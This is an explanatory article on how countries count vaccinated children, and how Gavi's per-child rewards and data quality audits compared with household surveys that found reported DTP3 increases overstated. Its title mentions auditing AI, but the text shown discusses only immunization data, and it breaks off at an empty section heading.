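# Reported Vaccination Coverage and Independent Household Surveys: Gavi's Payments per Immunized Child and the Lesson for Auditing AI

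## How do countries count vaccinated children?

Vaccination coverage is the share of children of a given age who have received a given vaccine. Health ministries use it to manage their immunization programmes, and the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF publish it every year for each WHO member state. Countries measure it in two main ways. For administrative coverage, a ministry adds up the doses that its clinics report and divides by the number of children who should have received them. For survey coverage, interviewers visit a random sample of homes and find out which children have had the vaccine.

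The two figures should be close, but *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) shows that they were 43 percentage points apart for Ethiopia in 2015. Clinic reports put coverage with the third dose of diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccine at 96%, while the Demographic and Health Survey (DHS), part of one of the two main international household survey programmes, put it at 53%. Ethiopia has more than three million births a year, so the gap represents well over a million infants. The choice of figure has also affected funding, because from 2000 Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, paid governments for each additional child they reported as having received that third dose.

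### The third dose as a yardstick

The DTP vaccine protects against the bacterial diseases diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Infants need three doses in their first year, and the third is called DTP3. Many countries now give DTP as part of a five-in-one "pentavalent" vaccine, whose third dose counts as DTP3.

Health agencies use DTP3 coverage to measure continuity of care as well as protection against three diseases. A vaccination team can reach a child once, in a campaign, without leaving any lasting service behind. To give a third dose, health workers have to see the same infant several times, so parents must come back and the clinic must have staff and vaccine at each visit. *Trends in DTP3 Vaccination in Asia (2012–2023)* gives this continuity of care as the reason the indicator is widely used. According to *The World of Immunization*, the indicator also makes it possible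 to compare countries and years, because every country recommends DTP.

The Global Vaccine Action Plan of 2012 set goals for DTP3 coverage, asking countries to reach 90% nationally and at least 80% in every district by 2015. *Global Routine Vaccination Coverage* (2013) puts worldwide coverage at 5% in 1974 and 83% in 2011. It had changed little by 2025, when 85% of infants, about 110 million children, completed the three doses, according to WHO's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026).

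### From the tally sheet to Geneva

Most data on DTP3 coverage start as marks on paper. *Assessing immunization data quality from routine reports in Mozambique* (Mavimbe, Braa and Bjune, 2005) traces these marks upward from Cuamba, a district of about 180,000 people in northern Mozambique. In each clinic one health worker, usually the midwife, vaccinates the child and marks the dose on a tally sheet. Every month the clinic adds up its marks and copies the totals onto a facility form. The district's immunization coordinator adds up the forms from the facilities and from the outreach teams that vaccinate in villages, then sends the province a single district form, which doesn't show which clinic gave which dose. The province types the district totals into a database and sends them to the ministry every quarter, which in 2003 it still did on floppy disk or paper.

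Once a year the ministry enters the national total on the Joint Reporting Form, a questionnaire that every country returns to WHO and UNICEF. The form has space for two coverage figures (Rau, Lüdecke and colleagues, 2022, *Data quality of reported child immunization coverage in 194 countries*). The administrative figure is calculated by simple division, while the "official" figure is the country's own best estimate and can correct the administrative one. Ethiopia made such a correction for 2013, reporting an administrative figure of 82% and an official figure of 72%.

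Higgins-Steele, Shendale and colleagues (2025), in *Recording vaccine doses administered*, collected 51 tally sheets from around the world and found that only 8 had instructions or a worked example. Only 17 had a space for the grand total of each dose, so with the others the health worker has to add it up on another piece of paper. Some sheets list each child by name, but others have only marks by vaccine and age group, which a supervisor cannot trace back to a child.

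Mavimbe and colleagues checked what happened to the numbers on their way up. For 2002 the tally sheets in Cuamba's seven vaccinating clinics showed 3,457 third doses. The clinics' own monthly reports came to 3,674, and the district's figure, with outreach left out, to 3,656. An excess of about 6% looks mild, but it was very unevenly spread. The largest clinic reported exactly the 2,282 doses on its sheets. Two small clinics, with 91 doses on their sheets between them, reported 315, and this accounts for the whole of the net excess. (One other clinic reported fewer doses than it had tallied.)

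Missing records are part of the explanation. One of the two small clinics had no tally sheets for most of the year, and children may have been vaccinated even if the sheets are missing. But health workers also described pressure from district managers, who asked why they had missed their targets, and some spoke of threats to their salaries. One said, "they want a good performance, so we provide them good data". At a quarterly meeting, a clinic presented coverage of 335% for BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine that infants get at birth. The meeting moved on after the health worker said that families from the neighbouring district were using the clinic.

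### The coverage formula and its two errors

The formula itself is one line:

administrative coverage (%) = reported DTP3 doses given to infants ÷ estimated number of surviving infants × 100

The upper number is the numerator and the lower number is the denominator. "Surviving infants" are children who live to their first birthday. Programmes use them as the denominator for DTP3 because a child who dies in the first weeks never reaches the age for a third dose. For vaccines due at birth, such as BCG, the denominator is all live births. The numerator comes from the tally sheets. The denominator usually comes from a census that may be many years old, projected forward using assumptions about births, deaths and migration.

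Suppose a district has 1,000 surviving infants and 850 of them receive the third dose, so true coverage is 85%. The table shows the administrative figure when one or both inputs are wrong.

| What goes wrong | Doses reported | Infants estimated | Administrative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 850 | 1,000 | 85% |
| Clinics report 20% too many doses | 1,020 | 1,000 | 102% |
| The census projection misses 20% of infants | 850 | 800 | 106% |
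| 10% too many doses, 10% too few infants | 935 | 900 | 104% |
| 10% too many doses, 10% too many infants | 935 | 1,100 | 85% |

In the last row, two errors cancel, and the district gets the right answer by luck. The size of the error also depends on the true coverage. If only 400 of the 1,000 infants had received the dose, the same projection, which missed a fifth of the infants, would turn a true coverage of 40% into a reported 50%. That is a serious error, but nobody reading the report would find 50% odd.

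Countries fairly often report impossible coverage figures. Stashko, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the quality and accuracy of national immunization program reported target population*, found DTP3 coverage above 100% in 6% of national reports for 2000 to 2016, and a third of countries had submitted at least one such report. Rau and colleagues found administrative coverage of 100% or more in 8% of reports for four vaccine doses from 2000 to 2019. Part of the reason is the denominator, the number of surviving infants. It was more than 10% below the United Nations' estimate in 19% of reports, which raises coverage, and more than 10% above it in 15%, which lowers coverage. In 9% of cases, a country reported more surviving infants than births.

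A coverage figure over 100% is clearly wrong, but Ethiopia's 96% was arithmetically possible, and nothing in the ministry's report gave readers a reason to doubt it. The population estimate does not seem to be the main problem in Ethiopia, since Pond and colleagues found that changes in this denominator explained little of the erratic year-to-year movement in reported coverage.

The two errors are hard to separate in practice. For 2015, for example, the health directorate of Techiman, a Ghanaian municipality of some 166,000 people, had a target population of 6,630 infants and reported 6,723 third doses of pentavalent vaccine, or 101.4%. It also reported 10,677 doses of BCG (161.0%) and 11,114 of the polio dose due at birth (167.6%). Baguune, Ndago and Adokiya (2017), in *Immunization dropout rate and data quality among children 12–23 months of age*, point out that BCG coverage should be the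 higher of these two. Ghanaian clinics may give BCG at any time in the first year but the birth dose of polio vaccine only in the first two weeks.

### Asking at the door

Early in 2016 the same researchers ran a household survey in Techiman. They chose 30 communities at random, with each community's chance of selection proportional to its size. In each one, interviewers started at one household and went on to the next nearest until they had 20 children aged 12 to 23 months, for a total of 600. Surveys usually use this age group because the children are old enough to have finished the first year's vaccines and young enough for the family to still have the record. The interviewer asked to see the child's vaccination card and copied down what was on it. If there was no card, the mother or other caretaker answered from memory.

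The large international programmes, DHS and UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS), follow the same outline but select households more strictly. Survey coverage is the share of sampled children who had the dose. The sample supplies both the numerator and the denominator, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how many infants the district has. However, surveys are expensive, and countries typically repeat a DHS only about every five years. The results can also be wrong because vaccination cards get lost and caregivers misremember doses.

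In Techiman, 564 of the 600 children surveyed, or 94%, had received the third dose. If that rate is accurate, the directorate's 101.4% could be too high for two reasons. If there were 6,630 infants, about 6,230 of them had the dose and the clinics reported about 490 too many. If all 6,723 doses were real, the municipality had about 7,150 infants and the target was about 520 too low. The survey results don't show which error occurred, or whether both did.

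The directorate used the same denominator, 6,630 infants, for every vaccine, so an error in it would have inflated coverage of BCG and the third pentavalent dose alike. The survey found similar coverage for the two (97.5% and 94%), yet the clinics reported almost 4,000 more doses of BCG. Either the BCG count is wrong or it includes children from elsewhere. Mothers from neighbouring districts who gave birth in Techiman and then took their babies home would produce this pattern, though Baguune and colleagues do not suggest this. They offer only guesses about poorly trained staff, weak supervision and a wrong population figure. They also call their comparison "inappropriate" because it sets reports for 2015 beside a survey from 2016. Children aged 12 to 23 months in February 2016 were born between early 2014 and early 2015, so many had their third dose before the reporting year began.

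### Four links

Governments buy vaccines so that fewer children die. Four links connect the pencil mark that records a dose to that outcome: dose reported, dose received, child immune, and death prevented. Each makes the next more likely, but any of them can fail on its own.

Administrative coverage is a count of reports. An auditor who goes back to the clinic and compares the monthly form with the tally sheet is still only comparing records, which may all be wrong even if they agree. Bloland and MacNeil (2019), in *Defining & assessing the quality, usability, and utilization of immunization data*, object that the usual audits leave the health worker's first entry mostly unexamined, although nobody higher up can correct a mistake made there.

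Counts of vaccinated children can be too high without any fraud, as happened in a Cambodian campaign against Japanese encephalitis, a brain infection spread by mosquitoes. According to *Improving community coverage of Japanese encephalitis vaccination*, staff at busy posts filled in the tally sheet and the child's card when the family arrived, before the child was vaccinated. Some families then gave up on the queue and went home. As a result, unvaccinated children had completed cards, and the tallies were higher than the number of vials used could account for.

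Household surveys test the second link, whether the child received the dose. The main reason to compare them with the reports is that they take place at the child's home, away from the clinic whose performance is in question. They are not fully independent, though, because the clinic fills in the vaccination card that the mother shows the interviewer. An interviewer who visited one of those Cambodian families would have copied from the card a dose that the child never received.

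Neither kind of figure covers the third link, whether children are immune. To find that out, researchers have to test blood for antibodies, as Ethiopia's health ministry planned to do for tetanus in a 2021 survey. Timing also matters, because a child who gets a dose months late is unprotected until then. *Coverage and timeliness of vaccination and the validity of routine estimates*, which draws on a registry of every child in one part of Kenya, calls survey coverage "a poor guide to population immunity". A summary measure that falls when children are vaccinated late was 7 to 24% lower than survey coverage for every vaccine except BCG. Officials in Niassa, the province around Cuamba, had seen epidemics of diseases such as measles in areas that reported high coverage, so they knew that the chain had broken somewhere, but not at which link.

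Deaths prevented are even harder to count, because no clinic or interviewer can observe how many children would have died without the vaccine. Researchers estimate that number with models, often using coverage figures as inputs, so errors in those figures carry through to the estimates of deaths prevented.

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they actually want to know. Reported doses are a proxy for doses received, coverage is a proxy for immunity, and DTP3 coverage is also a proxy for how well a country's routine services for infants work. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* (maternal, newborn and child health) calls coverage "an imperfect but helpful measure", which is true of most proxies. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what it stood for once people are rewarded or punished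 according to it.

The midwives of Cuamba could meet their targets by vaccinating more infants or by recording doses they had not given, and either would raise the ministry's figure by the same amount. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* describes the same risk for governments, which have a reason to inflate coverage when donors make funding depend on it.

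## What did Gavi pay for, and how did it check the reports?

Gavi gave governments such a reason in 2000, when it launched Immunization Services Support (ISS), which made cash payments for vaccination services in poor countries. Gavi calls it "possibly the first truly performance-based programme of its kind". After an initial grant, what a country received depended on how many more children it vaccinated. CEPA, a consultancy hired by Gavi, reported in its *GAVI Second Evaluation Report* (2010) that $381 million had been approved for 2001 to 2013, and that ISS money was less than 5% of what a country spent on immunization services.

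### From grant to reward

Gavi's support began with an investment phase, in which a government received a grant regardless of its results. *The accuracy and quality of immunisation information systems* (Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues) places this phase in years one and two, while Gavi describes a grant spread over three years. Nepal's Ministry of Finance records an award of $704,600 in 2001, which Gavi paid in two equal parts over two years.

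Governments could spend the money on any part of their immunization services, whenever they liked. CEPA found that on average they left about half of the available money unspent each year. Gavi may have paid late in the year, or ministries may have lacked the staff to use the money. Ministries may also have been saving it, since they could not be sure of a reward the following year.

In the reward phase, which began in year three, Gavi paid $20 for each additional infant who had received DTP3, provided the country's data were reliable. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues say Gavi counted the additional infants from "baseline figures", while Gavi says it counted them from "the previous year's target".

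Gavi rewarded increases in the number of children vaccinated, not in the percentage covered. If a country vaccinates 70% of its infants every year while the number of infants grows from 1,000,000 to 1,030,000, it vaccinates 21,000 more children with no improvement in coverage. At $20 each, they are worth $420,000. A country with a steady 1,000,000 infants would have to raise its coverage by 2.1 percentage points to earn the same. *GAVI Immunization Services Support Funding* (Chee, Hsi and colleagues, 2007), a study of the scheme's first five years, found that the population growth rate alone explained 76% of whether a country received rewards. There is a case for paying growing countries more, because they must vaccinate more children each year to keep the same coverage, but the rule rewarded some governments for their birth rate.

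An independent review committee recommended the rewards. According to Gavi's *Immunisation services support ISS update*, the committee relied on the administrative data in each country's Joint Reporting Form, which WHO and UNICEF looked over first. Gavi's Board settled the principles of the review process in June 2000. The Board wanted people from eligible countries on the committee and adopted measures against conflicts of interest (Gavi, 2000).

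### Why Gavi relied on the ministries' own figures

Gavi could have tied the money to household surveys. In a reply to a study that had compared the reports with surveys, it later called the use of administrative data a "conscious" decision by the Board. The Board wanted timely figures to manage performance, and it wanted to strengthen governments' own data systems rather than build a parallel one.

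Timeliness was a good argument for using countries' own reports, because Gavi needed a new figure each year to make yearly payments and household surveys were too infrequent to supply one. Sampling error would also have hidden most of the yearly gains Gavi wanted to reward. At 70% coverage, a survey of 2,000 children chosen at random has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, and real surveys, which sample children in clusters, usually have a larger one. A country therefore could not have used a survey to prove that its coverage had risen by 2 points in a year.

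Strengthening government systems was also a reasonable aim. A district manager needs to know each month which clinics are falling behind, and a national survey can't provide that information. If money depends on the clinic reports, the ministry has a reason to collect them on time and add them up properly.

However, both arguments are about running an immunization programme, where the people in charge gain nothing by misleading themselves. Under ISS, the ministry that compiled the count was part of the government that received the money.

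### What a false entry was worth

Suppose a country has 200,000 surviving infants and reported 120,000 third doses in its baseline year, which is 60% coverage. In year three it reports 135,000, and Gavi pays it $300,000 for the 15,000 additional children. If 6,000 of those children were never vaccinated, Gavi has overpaid by $120,000.

A false tally mark therefore earned $20, the same as a vaccinated child, and was much cheaper to produce, at a cost that did not rise with coverage. Chee and colleagues estimated that vaccinating one additional child cost about $23 where coverage was lowest and $53 where it had reached 80%. On these figures the reward never quite covered the cost of vaccinating a child, and at high coverage it covered well under half. CEPA also thought that the incentive weakened as coverage rose, because the last 10 to 20% of children are the most expensive to reach.

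How long a false entry kept earning money depended on which year Gavi used for comparison. If Gavi measured every year against a fixed baseline, the country in the example could repeat its 6,000 invented doses and earn $120,000 each time. If Gavi measured each year against the one before, the invented doses would earn money only once, and the country would have to keep inventing them to avoid a drop. A ministry that corrected its records under this rule would lose money, because its first 6,000 real additional children would only bring the total back to its earlier level.

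Gavi paid the $20 to the government, not to the midwives who filled in the forms. This weakens the simplest explanation, that health workers invented children for cash. But midwives in Cuamba were under pressure from their managers even without any payment from Gavi, and CEPA reports that several countries passed part of the rewards down to provinces and districts. CEPA understood that this improved both incentives and coverage, but it also brought the money closer to the people who filled in the forms.

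### Recounting the doses

Gavi checked the reports with a data quality audit. WHO developed the procedure, and a consortium of outside firms tested it in eight countries in 2001. Gavi then hired independent companies to audit every country whose initial grant was above $100,000.

Two external consultants spent two weeks in each country, with two staff members from the national immunization programme. They started at the ministry, then visited four districts and six health units (clinics or other vaccination posts) in each, 24 in all. The districts were drawn at random, with each district's chance proportional to the number of DTP3 doses it had reported. At each unit, the auditors recounted the third doses by hand from the previous calendar year's tally sheets or registers.

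They then calculated a verification factor for each district:

verification factor = (doses recounted in the six clinics ÷ doses those clinics had reported to the district) × (doses in the district's own total ÷ doses the ministry had on file for the district)

The left-hand ratio tests the step from clinic to district, and the right-hand ratio tests the step from district to ministry. The national factor is the weighted average of the four districts. A factor below 1 means over-reporting, because the ministry has recorded more doses than the auditors can trace, and a factor above 1 means under-reporting.

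Suppose six clinics in a district reported 4,000 doses, but auditors find 3,400 on the tally sheets, a ratio of 0.85. The district's own total is 19,000 doses, but the ministry lists 20,000 doses for the district, a ratio of 0.95. The verification factor is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81, so about a fifth of the doses the ministry counts for this district have no supporting record.

Liverpool Associates in Tropical Health's *GAVI DQA, Burkina Faso* (2005) gives the counts for every clinic in one real audit, which covered the year 2004. Added up by district, they look like this:

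| District | Doses the six clinics had reported | Doses recounted | Recounted ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dédougou | 3,401 | 3,395 | 1.00 |
| Léo | 2,416 | 2,492 | 1.03 |
| Sector 30 | 5,064 | 4,429 | 0.87 |
| Zorgho | 2,298 | 2,301 | 1.00 |

The simple average of the four ratios is 0.98, and the auditors' final national factor was 0.974. Almost all of the shortfall came from one clinic, Dassasgho in Sector 30, which had 1,275 doses in the reports and 684 on its sheets. The auditors traced this mainly to an error in the December figure, written as 739 instead of 73. The other 23 clinics had slightly more doses on their sheets (11,933) than in the reports (11,904). In Léo district, an error made the reported figure too low when one clinic's September figure was entered in the district's file as 34 instead of 93.

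At $20 a dose, the December slip alone was worth $13,320. That would have mattered little to Burkina Faso, which reported 66,766 more third doses in 2004 than in 2003. If the whole rise counted towards the reward, it was worth more than $1.3 million.

The same report shows that the audit team's two national members were the immunization programme's head of planning and one of its data managers, and that one of them went along to every district. They knew the forms and the clinics, and Gavi wanted the audits to train national staff, but this meant that people responsible for the figures helped to check them. A working group of vaccine experts has made nearly the opposite complaint in its summary report, *Improving the quality and use of immunization and surveillance data*, which lists among the audit's limitations that countries neither owned nor led it.

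### Pass or fail

Gavi's partners agreed on a pass mark of 80%, which a country had to reach to receive its reward. A country that fell short had to write its own plan for improving its reporting system, and Gavi encouraged it to try a second audit two years later. Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the First Five Years of GAVI Immunization Services Support Funding* (2008) explains that Gavi intended both the reward and the data condition to encourage countries to make the necessary investments.

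Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues mention no deduction for a country that passed this threshold with doses missing. If there was none, a country with a factor of 0.81 would receive as much per reported child as a country with a perfect score. In the example above, a factor of 0.81 would mean that 25,650 of the 135,000 reported doses (19%) were untraceable, far more than the 15,000 Gavi was paying for.

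Some of the increase may still have been real. If the same share of doses had been untraceable in the baseline year, about 12,000 of the 15,000 additional children would still have had a record. But the auditors checked only one year, and the reward depended on the difference between two, so the audit couldn't show how much of the increase was real.

The penalty for failing raised another problem, because countries with poor records often had poor health services too. Chee and colleagues found that "low income countries under stress" applied for the money later than others and were less likely to receive rewards. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues ask whether such a system harms the countries that most need help, and whether it tempts governments into "creative" reporting, but they don't answer either question.

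### How countries did

The 2002 and 2003 audits covered 27 countries. Auditors classed a clinic as consistent if they could recount between 85% and 115% of the doses it had reported. Of 557 clinics, 53% were consistent, 40% had over-reported and 7% had under-reported. The national verification factor ranged from 0.40 to 1.06, and in Nigeria and Sudan the data were too poor to calculate one.

A clinic could over-report in this sense without inventing any vaccinations. Of the 223 clinics that had over-reported, the main problem in 120 was that the sheets and the reports disagreed. In 80 it was missing sheets, usually because staff had not kept the previous year's, and the rest had both problems. The auditors could count only the sheets they found, so a clinic that had vaccinated every child but thrown its sheets away would score as badly as one that had vaccinated nobody.

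By 2005 auditors had completed 47 audits in 41 countries, and 21 of the countries had failed their first audit. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues found that a country's verification factor correlated strongly with the quality of record-keeping in clinics (0.73) but not significantly with the quality of record-keeping at the ministry (0.21).

Each audit sampled only four districts, so whether a country passed or failed depended partly on chance. In the audits of 2002 and 2003, the 95% confidence interval extended on average about 30 percentage points on either side of a national factor. A country that scored 75% and failed might well have passed if four other districts had been drawn. Auditors also left out districts they could not reach, mostly because of fighting or terrain. These made up more than a fifth of all districts in nine of the audits, and 55% in Yemen. Record-keeping was probably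 no better in the excluded districts than in the rest of the country.

Six of the 21 countries that failed had a second audit two or three years after the first. All six scored higher and passed.

| Country | First audit (95% interval) | Second audit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 58% (19–96) | 96% (81–111) |
| Cameroon | 48% (15–81) | 89% (53–125) |
| Guinea | 57% (1–113) | 95% (92–99) |
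| Kenya | 50% (8–91) | 85% (68–103) |
| Madagascar | 58% (42–75) | 100% (83–117) |
| Sudan | 69% (18–121) | 96% (89–103) |

The intervals overlap in every country except Madagascar, and Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues warn that the true factors may not have changed in the others. These countries were also selected for a second audit because they had scored badly on the first, and some will have scored badly through an unlucky draw of districts. Those countries would tend to score better the next time even if nothing had changed.

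The improvement should not all be put down to luck, though. The auditors also scored each clinic's record-keeping out of 5, and these scores rose by a statistically significant amount in all six countries. The median rise was 2 points, a large gain in two or three years. The authors do not claim that the audits caused it, since they had no comparison countries. They also disclose that most of them had worked for the firms that carried out the audits, and that the other two worked for WHO and Gavi.

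Trap and colleagues (2011), in *Performance Based Reward for Immunization*, are more confident, and conclude that Gavi's combination of audit, advice and money was effective. They looked at nine countries with two consecutive audits, covering 421 clinics, and found that both the quality of reporting and the immunization system had improved. Coverage also rose in eight of the nine. But the study has no comparison group of countries without the scheme, and coverage was rising in many poor countries in those years. If the coverage figures came from clinic reports, they may also be inflated, because the payments gave countries a reason to report a rise.

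CEPA drew on interviews and country visits as well as the scores. It also judged the audit a real contribution by Gavi and noted that other organizations had built similar tools. It said that data problems persisted in Mali and Nigeria after their audits.

### What a recount could not show

The verification factor does not include a population figure, so a ministry that used the wrong population figure to calculate coverage could still get a perfect score. That error alone did not earn the ministry money, because Gavi paid per immunized child.

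Auditors did ask about denominators, but the answers counted towards quality scores that did not affect the payment. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues found that districts and the ministry used the same population figures in only 14% of the audits that covered the point. In the audits of 2002 and 2003, 18 countries had at least one district with coverage above 100%. Even a careful audit could leave a district's coverage unclear. One report by Liverpool Associates in Tropical Health gives three different figures for Léo district in 2004 (98.3%, 95.0% and 93.9%).

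A more serious gap concerns the numerator. The auditors compared paper records with other paper records, so they could catch a clinic whose monthly report was higher than its tally sheets. They would have caught the two small clinics in Cuamba that did this. But those clinics could have brought the factor to 1 either by reporting fewer doses or by adding marks to the sheets.

Burkina Faso shows how hard it is to tell what a change in score means. After the country failed its first audit in 2002, the ministry introduced tally sheets on the auditors' advice. By the second audit all 24 clinics were using them, and Liverpool Associates in Tropical Health give the sheets as a reason why the factor had risen from 0.57 to 0.97. Much of the gain may therefore come from new records of doses that clinics were already giving. The sheets are still useful because a supervisor can check them. But staff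 at two or three clinics entered doses in batches instead of daily, and a recount counts marks made from memory the same as marks made when each child was vaccinated. The auditors wrote that they "saw no manifest sign of fraud", but a careful fraud would have left no sign in the documents they compared.

A recount could miss errors even without fraud. It would have matched the reports at the Cambodian campaign posts where staff filled in the sheets too early.

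Stock records could have helped check the reports, because a clinic can't give more doses than it receives. The auditors looked at vial ledgers, but in the audits of 2002 and 2003 only about a third of clinics had a complete one for DTP. In Burkina Faso, the auditors couldn't calculate how much vaccine the country had wasted because many clinics left that part of the form blank. Clinics could also claim that missing vials had been wasted, so even a complete ledger would have revealed only large fabrications.

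Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues list the failure to verify "immunisations actually administered to children" among the audit's limitations. Verifying them would have required home visits, which the procedure did not include.

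## How far did reports exceed the surveys?

DHS interviewers were already visiting homes for other reasons, so researchers could compare the ministries' figures with what families told the interviewers. *Validity of reported vaccination coverage in 45 countries* (Murray, Shengelia and colleagues, 2003) did this for 1990 to 2000. From the surveys, it counted only valid doses, meaning those given on WHO's schedule, with the first at six weeks or later and at least four weeks between doses. Children without cards had no dates to check, so for them the researchers used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and corrected for differences between children with and without records.

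*Developing countries overstate vaccination coverage*, Crabb's news article in WHO's *Bulletin*, reports that valid coverage ranged from 11% to 77% across 67 surveys, and that more than half of the official reports were at least 20% higher than the survey estimate. Part of this gap arises because clinics count all third doses, including those given too early, while the survey figure excludes the early ones. The gap therefore overstates how many reported doses were never given.

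The gap was wider where reported coverage was higher. Some of that pattern is to be expected, because over-reporting for any reason raises a country's reported coverage. The researchers also found that changes in reported coverage did not correlate with changes in survey coverage. That matters more for ISS, which paid for changes. If each ministry had over-reported by the same share every year, its reports would still have risen when coverage rose. In these countries, a reported rise was a poor sign that a survey would find one too, although survey errors would also have weakened the correlation.

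The data end in 2000, before Gavi paid any rewards, so ISS can't have caused this gap. Shengelia, who led the work, told Crabb that his team could not say how much financial incentives in general had contributed to it.

### Estimating the years without a survey

Checking Gavi's payments required a survey-based figure for every year, but most countries had a survey only every few years. In *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008) set out to fill these gaps for 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. They worked at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Murray was again a co-author.

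Lim and colleagues gathered 590 surveys of very different quality. For 225 of them, all from international programmes such as DHS and MICS, they had each child's record and could calculate coverage themselves. Another 78 international surveys came with only a result and a sample size. The other 287 were national surveys, and about half of these did not give the sample size. They excluded 88 national surveys as outliers.

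One survey can supply coverage figures for several years. Children aged 12 to 23 months show coverage in the previous year, and children aged 48 to 59 months show coverage three years before that. Figures from the older children could be misleading if unvaccinated children had died or moved away more often than vaccinated ones. To test this, Lim and colleagues compared estimates for birth cohorts covered by two surveys. For Indonesia, for example, they estimated 1990 coverage from a 1991 survey and a 1994 survey. In nine of 11 such comparisons, the figure from one survey was consistent with the other's 95% confidence interval.

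For the years still missing, they used a method of their own called bidirectional distance-dependent regression. "Bidirectional" means that it looks both backward and forward in time:

S = β₀ + β₁S(past) + β₂S(future) + β₃A + ε

Here S is survey coverage in the missing year, S(past) is survey coverage *p* years earlier, S(future) is survey coverage *f* years later, and A is administrative coverage in the missing year. The β terms are weights estimated by the regression, and ε is the error. Before using A, the researchers adjusted it for the average difference between that country's administrative and survey figures.

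Suppose a country has survey figures for 2000 and 2005 and the researchers want one for 2003, so *p* is 3 and *f* is 2. They take every case, from any country, in which they know survey coverage for some year, for three years before it and for two years after it. A regression on these cases gives the weights, which they apply to the country's 2000 and 2005 figures. They ran a separate regression for each combination of *p* and *f*, and had 426 cases when both were 1. They also put the percentages through a logit transformation, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

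To test their method, the researchers hid 20% of the survey figures and predicted them from the rest. The method did about as well as multiple imputation, a standard technique for missing data. They preferred their own method because multiple imputation produced implausible trends in countries with few surveys.

The regression is least reliable after a country's last survey, because there is no later figure to use. Statisticians at Norway's national statistics office reviewed the study for Norad, the country's aid agency. Their report, *Towards universal childhood immunisation* (Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues, 2009), gives Cambodia as an example. Survey coverage there rose sharply between 1999 and 2001, and the method would have missed the rise without the later surveys.

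They also point to Burkina Faso, which had no survey data between 2003 and 2006 and whose official figures rose above the range the method allowed. In those years the country reported 66,766 additional third doses and passed its second audit. The rise may have been real. If Gavi's money raised coverage quickly in some countries, Lim and colleagues would have underestimated the improvement wherever no survey had yet recorded it.

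### Additional children

Lim and colleagues estimated worldwide survey coverage as follows.

| Year | Survey-based DTP3 coverage | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 59% | 51–65% |
| 1990 | 65% | 60–68% |
| 2000 | 70% | 65–74% |
| 2006 | 74% | 70–77% |

Officially reported coverage was higher than survey coverage and rose faster. According to a University of Washington press release, reported coverage rose from 81% when Gavi was launched to 90% in 2006, while survey coverage rose from 69% to 74%.

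The best-known result concerns the 51 countries that received ISS money. Up to 2006 they reported 13.9 million additional children vaccinated with DTP3, and the surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, the survey figure was worth $150 million ($115 million to $184 million), but Gavi had paid out $290 million. (The reported children would have earned $278 million at that rate, so the payments did not match the reports exactly either.)

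These are additional children, beyond those the countries were already vaccinating. Some newspapers and websites left out the word "additional". HealthDay (2008), for example, reported that "only 7.4 million children" in the ISS countries had been immunized, which would be a small fraction of the true number.

The distinction also explains how the overstatement could be so large. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 infants every year and vaccinates 600,000 of them in its baseline year, which it reports correctly. Later it vaccinates 650,000 and reports 700,000. The reported total is less than 8% too high, but the reported increase, which Gavi paid for, is twice the real one.

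The survey figure of 7.4 million also depends on population estimates. A survey gives a percentage, which Lim and colleagues converted to a number of children using United Nations data on the number of infants. If those data were too low for a country, the survey-based number would be too low, and the gap would look bigger than it was. Roll-Hansen and colleagues show how much estimates can differ. For India in 2004, one source implies 23.6 million surviving infants and another 25.7 million.

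India also reported two different figures for DTP3 coverage that year, 87% to WHO and UNICEF and 63.6% to Gavi. Differing estimates of the number of infants explain only part of the gap, since using the lower estimate would raise the figure reported to Gavi to about 69%. Roll-Hansen and colleagues complain that Lim and colleagues don't always make clear which of the two reports they mean by "official" coverage.

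### Country by country

The University of Washington sorted 47 of the 51 countries into four groups by how far their reported increase exceeded the increase in the surveys. CTV News' *Dozens of nations exaggerate vaccine figures* names the other four, where the surveys showed no additional immunized children. The university probably left them out because the ratio of the reported increase to the surveyed increase can't be calculated when the surveyed increase is zero.

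| Reported increase compared with surveys | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys showed no increase | 4 | Armenia, Somalia, Zimbabwe, Myanmar |
| More than four times as high | 6 | Pakistan, Tajikistan, Togo, Lesotho, Liberia, Zambia |
| More than twice as high | 10 | Niger, Guinea, Chad, Indonesia, Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| Higher, but less than twice | 23 | Mali, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Sudan |
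| Lower than in the surveys | 8 | |

In Niger and Mali, officially reported coverage was almost 100%, while the surveys put it closer to 50%. The two countries are in different rows of the table because it compares increases in coverage. Mali had one of the widest gaps in coverage of any ISS country, but its reported increase was less than double the increase in the surveys. The university does not name Zambia among the countries with the widest gaps, but Zambia's reported increase was more than four times the increase in the surveys. Where the real increase was small, a modest error in total coverage was enough to make the reported increase several times too large.

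The figures for single countries are much less certain than the total for all 51, because errors in individual countries partly cancel in the total. Sudan reported 265,951 additional children, but the survey-based interval runs from a fall of 203,611 to a rise of 453,767, so the surveys can't show whether Sudan was vaccinating more children than before. Roll-Hansen and colleagues think Sudan should get the benefit of the doubt, and they call the main country table misleading because it omits the intervals, which are in an appendix.

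Lim and colleagues also compared the surveys with Gavi's own audits. For each audited country, they divided survey coverage by administrative coverage to get a verification factor based on household surveys instead of paper records. If the audits had been good at finding over-reporting, countries with low survey-based factors should also have had low audit factors, but the correlation was negative. The audits sampled only four districts per country, which would add noise and weaken any correlation, but noise alone would not make a positive correlation negative. Roll-Hansen and colleagues conclude that the audits were not assessing the official data effectively.

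### How much did Gavi overpay?

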